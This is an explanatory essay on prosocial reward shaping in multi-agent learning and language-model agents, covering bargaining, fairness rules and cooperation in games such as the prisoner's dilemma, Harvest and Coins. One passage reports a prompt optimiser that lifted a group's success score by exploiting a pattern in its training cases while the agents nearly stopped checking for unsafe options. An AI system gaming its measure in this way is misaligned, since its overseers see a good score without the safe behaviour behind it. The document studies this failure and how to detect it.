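Two agents with a weight of 1/2 do not mind which of them goes through the doorway first. But the one that goes first earns 3 raw points and the one that waits earns 1, and the waiting agent's owner may mind a lot. So a group can settle who acts and still have a problem dividing the gains. Prosocial shaping can either resolve or create such disputes.

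### How shaping can start a dispute

In Game B, selfish agents both defect and earn 1 each, so they have no dispute over who gets more. At a prosocial weight of 0.3, the game becomes chicken. Each stable outcome gives one agent 5 raw points and the other 0, and each agent prefers the outcome in which it is the one that defects. Even if they took turns, they would average only 2.5 each, less than the 3 each they would get from mutual cooperation.

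*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) argues more generally that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents do not have, and that even without such problems, agents who care somewhat about others but more about themselves can end up with lower total welfare than selfish agents. In Game B total welfare rises, so the harm comes from how it is divided.

Raising the weight above 0.4 resolves this dispute, because cooperation is then dominant and both agents earn 3. Other disputes are harder to resolve.

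### Agreeing on a lopsided outcome

Suppose two agents each choose between two projects. If both choose project X, agent 1 gets six points and agent 2 gets one. If both choose project Y, they get three points each. If they choose different projects, neither gets anything.

With a prosocial weight of w, agent 1 values X at 6 − 5w and agent 2 values it at 1 + 5w. Both value Y at 3.

| w | Agent 1's value for X | Agent 2's value for X | Agent 1 wants | Agent 2 wants |
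|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | X | Y |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 2.25 | X | Y |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | X | X |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 4.75 | Y | X |

When the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, both agents prefer X, though they could still get stuck on Y because an agent that switches alone gets nothing. Under X, agent 2 earns 1 point when it could have earned 3. Its consent isn't evidence that the division is fair, because the designer produced that consent by choosing the weight.

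Whether this matters depends on who receives the points. If one company owns both agents, a total of 7 points is better than 6, however they are split. If the agents negotiate for two households, the second household loses 2 points and its agent does not object.

Above 0.6, the agents disagree again, but each now holds out for the option that is better for the other. Agent 1 insists on Y and agent 2 insists on X, and if neither gives in, both get nothing. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (Bergstrom, 1989) presents a similar puzzle, in which Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. If each cares more about the other's helping than about their own, they will argue over a shared plate as two selfish diners would, except that each wants the other to have more.

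It also matters what exactly the lovers care about. Suppose Romeo cares about Juliet's happiness instead of her spaghetti, and her happiness depends in turn on his. If each person's happiness is their own spaghetti plus k times the other's happiness, then

Romeo's happiness = (his spaghetti + k × her spaghetti) / (1 − k²)

At k = 0.5, a plate of his own adds 1.33 to his happiness and a plate of hers adds 0.67, so he chooses as he would with a prosocial weight of 1/3. At k = 0.9, the plates add 5.3 and 4.7. At k = 1 there is no finite answer, and above 1 the formula implies that every plate makes both of them less happy. Feeding each agent's shaped reward into the other's creates the same loop, which a designer can avoid by using only raw rewards.

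### Different ideas of fairness

So far both agents have had the same preference, but two designers working separately may choose different ones. Suppose agent 1 keeps its weight of 1/2, so it wants X, and agent 2 is averse to inequity. Agent 2 then values X at 1 − 5a, where a is the strength of its aversion to being behind, and it wants Y for any value of a.

If agent 1 insists on X, agent 2 accepts when a is below 0.2 and prefers no agreement when a is above 0.2. For example, X is worth 0.5 to agent 2 at a = 0.1 and −1.5 at a = 0.5, while no agreement is worth 0.

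If the agents train together, this stubbornness helps agent 2. Because agent 2 never gains by choosing X, agent 1 learns that insisting on X earns nothing and settles for Y. Agent 2 then earns 3 instead of 1. Envy only made cooperation harder in the prisoner's dilemmas, but here it gives agent 2 bargaining power, so a designer who works for one side has a reason to build it in. If the agents train separately and then meet, agent 1 chooses X, agent 2 chooses Y, and both earn nothing.

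Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study this last situation in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They say normative disagreement arises when designers independently train agents on inconsistent principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone. In their basic example, which has nearly the same structure as X and Y, the two agents get 4 and 1 under one agreement, 2 and 2 under the other, and nothing if their choices don't match.

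They express each principle as a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the group. They treat two requirements as uncontroversial. The chosen outcome should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off, and the score should not depend on which agent gets which payoff. Together, these requirements exclude some demands. If one agreement gives two agents payoffs of 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no welfare function that meets both requirements favours the second.

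They do not settle the choice between X and Y. If the agents can also toss a weighted coin that both can see, four standard rules give four different answers:

| Rule | What it aims for | Chance of X | Average raw rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest total | 100% | 6, 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each agent gets the same fraction of its best possible gain | 43% | 4.29, 2.14 |
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 25% | 3.75, 2.50 |
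| Egalitarian | The largest gain for the worse-off agent | 0% | 3, 3 |

This difficulty does not arise in symmetric games. If one agreement gives the two agents 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3, every impartial rule allows a fair coin toss between the agreements.

### What happens when agents with different principles meet

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. One was a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns a cooperative policy and a punishment policy for when its partner seems to defect. The cooperative policy maximises a chosen welfare function, which was either the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality. The other, LOLA, is a form of opponent-aware learning that uses no explicit welfare function.

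Agents from separate training runs usually still cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, because there was only one cooperative outcome to find. In the repeated game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, and in an unequal version of the coin game, separately trained agents did slightly worse than pairs that had trained together if they shared a welfare function, and much worse if they didn't.

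LOLA agents also failed in the repeated game when paired with agents from separate training runs, although nobody had given them principles that could conflict. The runs had settled on different agreements, so two designers with identical views can still produce incompatible agents.

In the unequal coin game, agents can come into conflict because they follow different principles. They get the highest total payoff by always collecting a coin that they can only take together, but this favours one of them. The payoffs are more equal if the other agent sometimes takes a coin of its own. The tit-for-tat agents mistook some of this behaviour for defection and punished it. A total-maximiser paired with an inequality-averse agent scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the best result under one of the two principles.

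When the principles were swapped, the score was apparently 0.92, probably because the favoured agent was then the one willing to share and its partner did not ask for more.

A simple argument shows why self-serving principles lead to such low payoffs. Suppose agent 1 insists on X and agent 2 on Y, and that both agreements are equilibria. Agent 1 cannot get more than 3 against a partner that follows its policy for Y, because otherwise agent 1 would gain by abandoning Y, and Y would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, agent 2 cannot get more than 1. Stastny and colleagues state a limit like this for every mismatch, but the argument works only when each agent insists on the agreement that favours itself. That fits the gap between 0.12 and 0.92.

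Their remedy is to make an agent flexible by giving it a set of acceptable principles. If the agent notices that its partner is following another principle in the set, it picks again at random, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the coin game, replacing the inequality-averse agent with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and two flexible agents scored 0.91. In the repeated game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no principle in common.

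But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If its partner accepts only the inequality-averse principle, the flexible agent ends up following it too. Each owner would therefore want their own agent to be stubborn and the other's to be flexible, which puts the owners in a game of chicken.

The experiments used small networks and a hand-written list of principles. They also assumed that each agent knew its partner's true rewards, which owners may have reasons to misstate.

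### Comparing one agent's points with another's

If agent 2's rewards triple, X gives the agents 6 and 3, and Y gives them 3 and 9. At a weight of 1/2, X is then worth 4.5 to each agent and Y is worth 6, so both now prefer Y. The outcomes themselves may be the same, since agent 2's software might measure cloth in feet where agent 1's uses yards. Multiplying agent 2's original rewards by any number above 1.5 reverses the choice.

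A prosocial weight therefore contains an exchange rate between the agents' points, which is one to one unless the designer chooses another.

The rate affects whether the agents cooperate as well as how they divide the gains. In Game C, both agents cooperate if they have a weight just above 0.25. If agent 2's rewards triple, agent 1 gives up 1 point to add 9 to its partner's reward, so its threshold falls to 0.1. Agent 2 gives up 3 points to add 3 to agent 1's reward, so its threshold rises to 0.5. At a shared weight of 0.3, agent 1 cooperates and gets a raw reward of 0, while agent 2 defects and gets 12.

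Some of the rules for choosing between X and Y are immune to this. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same chance of X after the tripling as before. The utilitarian rule switches from always choosing X to always choosing Y, and the egalitarian rule goes from never choosing X to choosing it two times in three. (With equal weights, the logarithmic objective of Xu and colleagues ranks outcomes by the same product as the Nash rule, so tripling does not affect it either.)

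Preferences for equality are especially sensitive to units because they compare rewards directly. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds 5 years to every possible sentence. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the record serves 6 years and the other serves 1. If only the prisoner with the record defects, that prisoner serves 5 years and the other serves 3, so the defector still appears worse off despite having exploited the other.

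Inequity aversion then encourages the exploitation. Defecting saves this prisoner one year and also narrows the gap from 5 years to 2. With a = 0.5, defecting raises its shaped reward from −8.5 to −6, a gain of 2.5 instead of 1.

### Unequal agents in Coins and Harvest

To see how this affects learning agents, Demir and colleagues built unequal versions of two familiar environments. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent each get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour. Their version of Harvest has ten agents, which can use a beam to remove each other for 25 steps.

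| World | How the agents differ |
|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | One agent gets 0.5 per coin and loses 1 when its partner takes its coin; the other gets 1.5 and loses 3 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five agents get 0.5 per apple and five get 1.5 |
| Coins, unequal effects | After one agent takes its partner's coin, only that agent's own coins appear for 25 steps |
| Harvest, unequal effects | Five of the ten agents have a beam with a larger radius |

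The study trained selfish agents, agents with standard inequity aversion and agents with target-angle SVO. Selfish agents did badly in all four worlds. In Coins with unequal rewards, they picked up coins of either colour and their average return fell to about zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation there, but the agent with the larger rewards struggled. SVO helped only a little.

The most striking failures came in Harvest with unequal rewards. An agent that gets 0.5 per apple has to pick three times as many apples as a high-reward agent to earn the same reward. Under inequity aversion, the penalty for falling behind was so heavy that the low-reward agents stopped moving. The high-reward agents then collected the remaining apples at a sustainable pace. A designer who checked only whether the apples kept growing would have counted this as a success.

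Under SVO, the low-reward agents attacked the high-reward ones. Both types used the beam about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the low-reward agents were choosing their targets. The SVO formula gives them an incentive to do this. If all ten agents pick apples at the same rate, a low-reward agent has a reward angle of about 65°, 20° above a target of 45°. Removing a high-reward agent brings the angle closer to the target.

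Differences in the agents' abilities caused milder problems. In Harvest with unequal beams, inequity-averse agents earned higher returns and had less conflict than selfish agents, but the gap in returns between agents with different beams was wider.

### Three corrections

Demir and colleagues changed both preferences in three ways. They rescale each agent's smoothed reward to its own range before comparing it with anyone else's:

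rescaled reward = (current − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

The lowest and highest values come from the current episode. The rescaling affects only the social part of the shaped reward, so each agent still receives all its own points. When the two prisoners' outcomes are rescaled using the whole range of possible sentences, mutual cooperation gives each 0.67, and an exploiter gets 1 while its victim gets 0, so the previous conviction no longer obscures who exploited whom.

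Demir and colleagues also multiply each agent's social penalties by a number specific to that agent. Agents whose actions have larger effects get a higher number, so they face a stricter standard. The designer sets these numbers by hand, although the paper suggests agents could learn them. The remaining change is the local version described earlier, in which agents estimate the rewards of other agents they cannot see.

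With all three changes, both inequity-averse agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own coins, and learned this faster than with the standard formula. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the low-reward agents went back to work under inequity aversion, and under SVO they no longer singled out the high-reward agents. In the worlds with unequal effects, the corrected preferences produced more cooperation in Coins and made the two types of agents behave more alike in Harvest. These comparisons apply all the changes together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

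### What rescaling assumes about fairness

Rescaling treats two agents as equally well off when each has reached the same point in its own range. In Harvest, a low-reward agent should then be content with a third of what a high-reward agent earns, provided both are doing as well as they can. This is reasonable if the rewards differ only in their units, but if one agent receives less for the same work, rescaling hides a disadvantage that a concern for fairness might be expected to correct.

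This measure gives an odd result when applied to X and Y. Under Y both agents earn 3, which is half of agent 1's best possible reward but all of agent 2's. The even split is therefore unequal by this measure, with agent 1 worse off.

The result also depends on options that nobody takes. On the rescaled scores, X has a total of 1.33 and Y a total of 1.5, so agents that maximise the total choose Y. Suppose we add an option Z that gives agent 1 nothing and agent 2 five points. This widens agent 2's range and lowers its rescaled scores for X and Y. The totals become 1.2 for X, 1.1 for Y and 1 for Z, so the agents switch from Y to X even though they don't choose Z. Stastny and colleagues list the same weakness for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which also measures each agent against its own best outcome.

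If the formula uses the range seen so far, an agent that has never done well in an episode has a low maximum, so a modest reward can put it at the top of its range. The formula would then count it as fully satisfied, even if the others had done far better. A designer who knows the true range in advance can avoid this, but in most simulated worlds, finding that range means training agents just to measure it.

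Rescaling is still clearly better than comparing raw points for recognising cooperation, but it is much weaker for deciding who deserves what, which matters more when people live with the results. Demir and colleagues review experiments in which unequal payoffs generally made people cooperate less. Several of these studies found that disadvantaged players defected more often, while another found that players with high rewards cooperated less.

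### Caring about an agent and paying it

A prosocial weight changes what an agent pursues in training, but not the raw reward it receives. When agent 2 agrees to X, its shaped reward is 3.5, but it receives only 1 point. Willis and colleagues raise a related objection to reward shaping in general, that the source of the additional reward is often left unexplained. Their contracts transfer actual rewards instead.

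Training is the same either way. What differs is who holds the points at the end.

The full-time cleaner in Willis and colleagues' Clean Up experiment shows how much the division of gains can matter. Before the agents shared rewards, three of the seven cleaned the river at the start of an episode and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned all the time and received part of the reward for every apple the others picked.

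As a rough example, suppose the group earns 4,613 points, its average when each agent kept 1/4 of its reward, and that six agents pick equal numbers of apples while the seventh cleans. Under the contract, the cleaner receives about 577 points and each picker ends up with about 673. With a prosocial weight of the same strength, the cleaner does the same work but earns nothing, and each picker keeps about 769.

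Transfers can also settle the dispute over X and Y. If agent 1 pays agent 2 between 2 and 3 points whenever they choose X, both earn more than they would from Y, even if both are selfish. A payment of 2.5 gives them 3.5 each, which also satisfies an inequity-averse agent. The owners can still argue about the exact payment, but only within a 1-point range, and they have no reason to give up the larger total.

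A transfer works only if the agents can make binding agreements and have a common currency that they all value equally, so it does not avoid the problem of units. If X saves agent 1 time and Y gives agent 2 better data, the agents may have nothing suitable to transfer.

Even with a common currency, a contract that secures cooperation may leave the division of the gains open. Willis and colleagues triple one agent's rewards in Game C, with a tiny adjustment. Cooperation is then dominant only if that agent keeps no more than half of its reward. Mutual cooperation pays the agents 9 and 3 before transfers. After the transfers needed for cooperation, they have 6 and 2, and 4 points remain to be divided. The agent with the tripled rewards cannot simply keep these points, because that would restore its incentive to defect.

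If the other agent gets all 4 points, both end up with 6. That is fair in that it is equal, but the tripled agent could object that it brought in three quarters of the rewards. Willis and colleagues suggest that a neutral party, which they call the lawyer, hold the spare points and share them among agents that cooperated. If the lawyer gives each agent 2, the tripled agent ends up with 8 and the other with 4. The owners still have to tell the lawyer what counts as fair, and Willis and colleagues leave that question to further work.

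Owners also need a reason to sign a contract. In the version of chicken that Willis and colleagues use, an agent that expects its partner to give way can defect and earn 4, whereas a contract that secures cooperation would leave it with 3. It has no reason to give up payoff for cooperation it already expects. Owners have more reason to sign before they know which agent is likely to give way, so the best time to agree on transfers is before the agents settle into their roles.

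## Applying the method to language-model agents

The learning agents described so far mostly began as untrained neural networks, so any tendency to cooperate had to come from their rewards. An agent built on a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful, so it may cooperate before anyone shapes its reward. It may also have learned the standard answers to the prisoner's dilemma from its training text. A designer can also instruct it in words to care about its partner.

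### Asking for a preference

Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group in Cleanup and Harvest, but such an instruction does not specify a prosocial weight. In Game A, weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.75 produce three different games, and the designer cannot tell from the prompt which one the model is playing.

The evidence on whether models act on such requests is mixed. According to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), prompts that state a norm, such as asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, have helped models use shared resources more sustainably. But in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games often ignored an explicit moral context, particularly when the moral choice lowered their payoff, which is when a designer most needs the preference to hold.

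*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses prompts to give models a social value orientation, so that a population of them reproduces the variety of human play. It measures success by how closely the models resemble people, which does not necessarily raise the group's reward.

### Training a small model on Game C

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the reward instead. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Game C.

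In each round, the model reads the payoff table and what both players did last time, then answers "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The prompt never mentions the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection, which makes it harder for the model to repeat something it has memorised. Its opponent is either a tit-for-tat player or a second model in training. Software computes a reward for each answer, and every few rounds a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, adjusts the model to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Training lasts 1,000 updates, and the researchers averaged their results over five runs.

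They compared four rewards:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Game (selfish) | Own points |
| Utilitarian | Own points + opponent's points |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Game + deontological | Own points, minus 3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated |

An answer other than the two permitted actions earned −6 under every reward.

The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, which is twice the reward given by a prosocial weight of 1/2. Cooperation is dominant in Game C at that weight, so training with this reward never involves a coordination problem.

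The rewards mostly had the intended effect. The selfish reward produced defection, and the utilitarian one produced mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent. Models with the deontological reward almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated. They also came to prefer cooperation in general, although their reward did not require it after the opponent defected. When two models learned together, the utilitarian ones defected slightly more often.

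Tennant and colleagues also switched some models from the selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training. These models partly unlearned their defection, and in later tests they played much like models that had received only the moral reward.

The selfish model's defection is odd, because tit-for-tat punishes defection. The model played five rounds against tit-for-tat between updates. Over those rounds, constant cooperation earns 12 or 15 points, depending on the opponent's first move, and constant defection earns 5 or 8. The training probably rewarded each answer only with the points from that round. A selfish model that learned from the whole sequence might have cooperated too, so the comparison may overstate the need for moral rewards.

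### What carried over to other games

The researchers then tested the trained models on four new games, with new action names and an opponent that moved at random. The table gives the payoffs, with the cooperator's first when one player cooperates and the other defects. It also lists the average total for a model that always makes the same choice.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average total, always cooperate | Average total, always defect |
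|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 1 | 4 |

(In Bach or Stravinsky, also known as the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to match but disagree about which option to match on. "Cooperate" and "defect" are only labels there.)

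The utilitarian model cooperated almost all the time in every game. Against a random opponent, always cooperating gives a higher total payoff on average than always choosing the other action in three of the games, and the same total in Bach or Stravinsky. Only the defective coordination game distinguishes a model that chooses actions to raise the total from one that has learned to pick the "cooperate" action, and in that game the utilitarian model picked the wrong action. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on the prisoner's dilemma alone may have biased the model towards cooperation regardless of its goal.

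The deontological model followed its rule in all five games, probably because the rule depends only on the opponent's last move and not on the payoffs.

Further checks give more reason for doubt, because they show that at least part of what the models learned was a habit about which answer to give. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original two action names, the models could not adapt. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfishly trained models looked more cooperative than the morally trained ones, apparently because they were choosing by position. The experiments used a very small model that had to answer without reasoning, and a larger one might generalise better.

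Designers can also train agents on examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on example decisions generated from a utility function with an adjustable moral weight. The weight expresses the strength of the moral preference as a number, though the model may learn something narrower than the utility function.

### Better group scores without more helping

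A designer can also leave the model unchanged and search for a prompt that raises the group's score. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this in a game where each of two agents has to choose from a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one is unsafe, and it can then post a warning. Finding out lowers its payoff by 0.10 and means giving up the chance to earn 0.35 from its own task.

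An automatic prompt optimiser called GEPA raised the success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%. But the agents had nearly stopped helping each other, with checks falling from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training cases the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, and the new prompt relied on that pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to 0% when he reversed it.

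His remedy, CREDIT, replays matched cases that differ in their hidden facts, with and without the check, and favours prompts under which checking affects the outcome. Agents with these prompts kept checking when the pattern changed. A prosocial reward computed from the group's score has the same weakness as the original optimiser, because it depends only on the result, not on how the agents reach it.

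### Cooperative habits before and after training

Malenfant also measured how models behave without added training. He fixed the partner's behaviour, told each model its payoffs, and varied the share of the benefit from checking that the model would receive. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when checking was slightly unprofitable for itself and always checked when it was slightly profitable. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of cases where doing so would lower its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

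This is not good evidence of a high prosocial weight. Fable sometimes said it put avoiding an unsafe choice ahead of the payoffs, and that priority might not carry over to a game about apples. In the full game, where the partner was another copy of Fable, its rate of checking fell from 55.6% when checking was free to 5.6% when it cost 0.15.

Cooperative habits can also disappear in training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each maximising its own reward. The models started with cooperative tendencies but became greedy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in two games about splitting items. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that cooperated too readily.

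The splitting games mostly test whether agents defect, although they look like division problems. For example, two agents might split ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 10 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and a book is worth 1 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2. If the agents claim more of an item than exists, they share it in proportion to their claims.

| | Partner claims only its valuable items | Partner claims everything |
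|---|---|---|
| Claim only own valuable items | 100 | 50 |
| Claim everything | 105 | 55 |

These are an agent's own payoffs, and they form a prisoner's dilemma in which greed and fear are both 5. As in Game C, increasing the prosocial weight turns the game directly into one where cooperation is dominant, here at a weight of about 0.09. Piche and colleagues also train agents to maximise the sum of all rewards, which puts the prosocial weight far above that threshold. Their preferred method, Advantage Alignment, is a form of opponent-aware learning that leaves each agent's own objective unchanged. It produced agents that cooperated but punished greedy partners.

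No published study appears to have trained language models with a prosocial reward on a coordination or division problem and then measured whether they handled it better. The evidence on how language models handle these problems comes from models without such training.

### Coordination

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all released by 2023. Each pair of models played many two-player games, with ten rounds of each. In games of the prisoner's dilemma type, GPT-4 earned 87% of the points it could have earned under ideal conditions, but this is not evidence of a prosocial preference, because it earned many of those points by defecting. Once its partner defected, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

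In the Battle of the Sexes, the players got 10 and 7 points for matching on one option, 7 and 10 for matching on the other, and nothing otherwise. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that favoured it, so with a partner that alternated between the two, it matched only half the time. Both players lost points in the other rounds, when GPT-4 could have earned 7 instead of 0 by choosing its partner's preferred option. A prosocial weight might have made GPT-4 more likely to do so, but even a selfish player had enough reason to.

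When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round. When they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns. In another experiment, with 195 people, this prompt improved coordination and raised the participants' scores in the Battle of the Sexes, but it did not significantly change their scores in the prisoner's dilemma.

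Some later models did better without help. In repeated play of the same kind of game, *FAIRGAME* (2025) found near-perfect coordination by the final rounds with Claude 3.5, moderate coordination with GPT-4o and little with Llama 3.1 405B.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates the failures of newer models. Two copies of a model played each game once, without communicating. A score of 1 means they reached the highest possible total payoff, 0 means the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 means the lowest total in the payoff table.

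| What the agents have to do | Games | GPT-5.6 Luna | Eleven smaller open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same action | Coordination, stag hunt | 0.86 to 1.00 | Generally positive |
| Choose different actions | Chicken, anti-coordination | 0.86 to 1.00 | Mostly near 0 in chicken; several below −0.5 in anti-coordination |
| Resist exploiting each other | Prisoner's dilemma, public goods | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma |
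| Match despite different favourites | Battle of the Sexes | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, some strongly negative |

Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven games. The smaller models had the most trouble taking different roles, as expected of copies that reason alike and so make the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna handled roles well but fell short in the dilemmas and the Battle of the Sexes. More concern for its partner could plausibly help it in the dilemmas, while the smaller models mainly need a way to tell themselves apart.

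The scores do not measure concern for others, however. In each prompt, the researchers told the model to maximise its own reward and said that the other player was the same model. A selfish model might cooperate because it predicts that a copy will make the same choice. The evidence on larger groups is also limited. In games with four to six agents and three actions, nearly all the open models' scores fell below zero, and the researchers did not test the two hosted models because of the cost.

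Other current models also have difficulty with public-goods games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested how models play when told how similar they are to their partners. In its public-goods game, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating. Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60%. Models cooperated at high rates in the stag hunt even without this information, because hunting together is already an equilibrium.

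When models share a resource, it is harder to tell why they fail to cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of models failed to preserve a renewable resource in an earlier test called GovSim, and that capable models can fail to cooperate even when they would lose nothing by cooperating. In the second case, the models have no selfish motive for a prosocial weight to counteract.

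### Division

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language models tended to cooperate over multiple rounds and that fairness was central to their reasoning. In bargaining, this focus on fairness can lead them to an equal split when a better agreement exists.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) measured how often this happened when agents negotiated over resources for projects with different needs. Both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds, or 6.1% of all rounds, had a suboptimal outcome. That overall rate ranged from 4.7% for GPT-5 Mini to 7.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

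The agents often settled on equal shares without asking what the other needed. Training them to value receiving equal quantities could strengthen this habit. Training them to put weight on each other's rewards would give them a reason to look for a better split, but they would still have to find out what each project required.

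## Testing which problem remains after training

Suppose a designer has trained a group with a prosocial weight, and the group earns 6 points a round out of a possible 10. Raising the weight reliably fixes this only if the agents still gain by exploiting each other. If they are stuck in a bad equilibrium, they may stay there even with a higher weight, and if they disagree about who gets what, they may need a different remedy. Five tests help to separate these causes. The tests assume that the agents can do the task, which the designer can check by training one agent alone.

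### Measuring payoffs in raw and shaped reward

The designer first freezes the group's policies and adds some that clearly cooperate and some that clearly defect, for example from agents trained on a team reward and agents trained selfishly. The policies play each other as they would for a Schelling diagram, but the designer fills in two payoff tables, one in raw reward and one in shaped reward. Willis and colleagues note that reducing a complicated game to a choice between fixed policies is called empirical game-theoretic analysis.

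With a linear weight, the designer can calculate the shaped table from the raw one. Inequity aversion and target-angle SVO depend on who was ahead at each step, so the software has to record the shaped rewards as the agents play.

The raw table should still look like a social dilemma. In Game A, defecting on a cooperator earns an extra raw point however well the shaping works. That gain is evidence that the preference is too weak only if it also appears in the shaped table. If the shaped table is an assurance game, the agents may have reached the worse equilibrium. If it is a game of chicken, they may not have settled which of them gives way.

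Both tables leave out any policy that the designer did not think of. Even a poor policy can matter because, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, strategies that no equilibrium uses can change the basins of attraction. A two-by-two table can therefore identify the equilibria correctly and still be wrong about which one the agents will reach.

### Adding a newcomer

A learning agent can search for profitable behaviour that is not in the tables. The designer replaces one member of the frozen group with a newcomer, trains it on the shaped reward, and checks whether it earns more shaped reward than the agent it replaced. If the newcomer does better while the others lose raw reward, it is exploiting them and the preference is too weak. If everyone does better, the original agent had probably not finished learning.

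The newcomer must learn from the shaped reward, because with the raw reward it would learn to defect even in a group that cooperates in Game A at a weight of 0.25.

Finding no gain is much weaker evidence, because there is nobody to exploit when everyone in the group already defects. Game A remains a prisoner's dilemma at a weight of 0.1 and becomes an assurance game at 0.25, but a newcomer among defectors does best by defecting in both cases. The designer should therefore repeat the test with the frozen cooperators from the payoff tables. Among them, a newcomer with a weight of 0.1 defects, while one with a weight of 0.25 cooperates.

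The newcomer may also fail to learn. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained similar agents, called exploiters, on their own raw reward against fixed partners to estimate the highest score an agent could get. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes the next version of the suite, lists 16 test scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than an agent acting at random, despite a billion steps of training. Five of them were in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where a different learning algorithm then did very well, which shows that a higher score had been possible.

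A selfish newcomer is a useful control. In a real dilemma, it should learn to exploit the frozen cooperators to increase its raw reward. If it doesn't, the designer can't conclude anything from a shaped newcomer that also doesn't exploit them.

### Restarting from cooperation

Next, the designer restarts training with the same preference but from cooperative policies. If the agents keep cooperating and earn more than the original group, that group was in the wrong equilibrium, and the remedies for an assurance game apply. If cooperation breaks down, either the preference is too weak or some agents object to the cooperative outcome.

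This reverses the method of Willis and colleagues, who started from selfish policies to test whether cooperation was the only stable outcome of learning. Both tests are worth running because reaching different stable outcomes from the two starting points is direct evidence of more than one equilibrium.

Too much exploration during the restart can make cooperation collapse even when it is an equilibrium. In Game A at a weight of 0.15, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates at least 95% of the time. Agents that choose at random in a fifth of rounds will defect by accident in a tenth of all rounds, which is enough to push cooperation below that threshold. Stopping too early can cause the opposite error, because cooperation may look stable when the agents have not yet had time to discover that defecting earns more. The restart should use little exploration and last about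 as long as the original training.

### Pairing agents from separate runs

So far, the agents have mostly kept the partners they trained with, but some groups include agents from different training runs, or will have to work with them later. In cross-play, the designer pairs agents from separate runs and compares their average score with the one they get with their training partners. A much lower score in cross-play suggests that the runs learned incompatible conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to swerve left in some runs and right in others, and so crash half the time when they meet robots from other runs.

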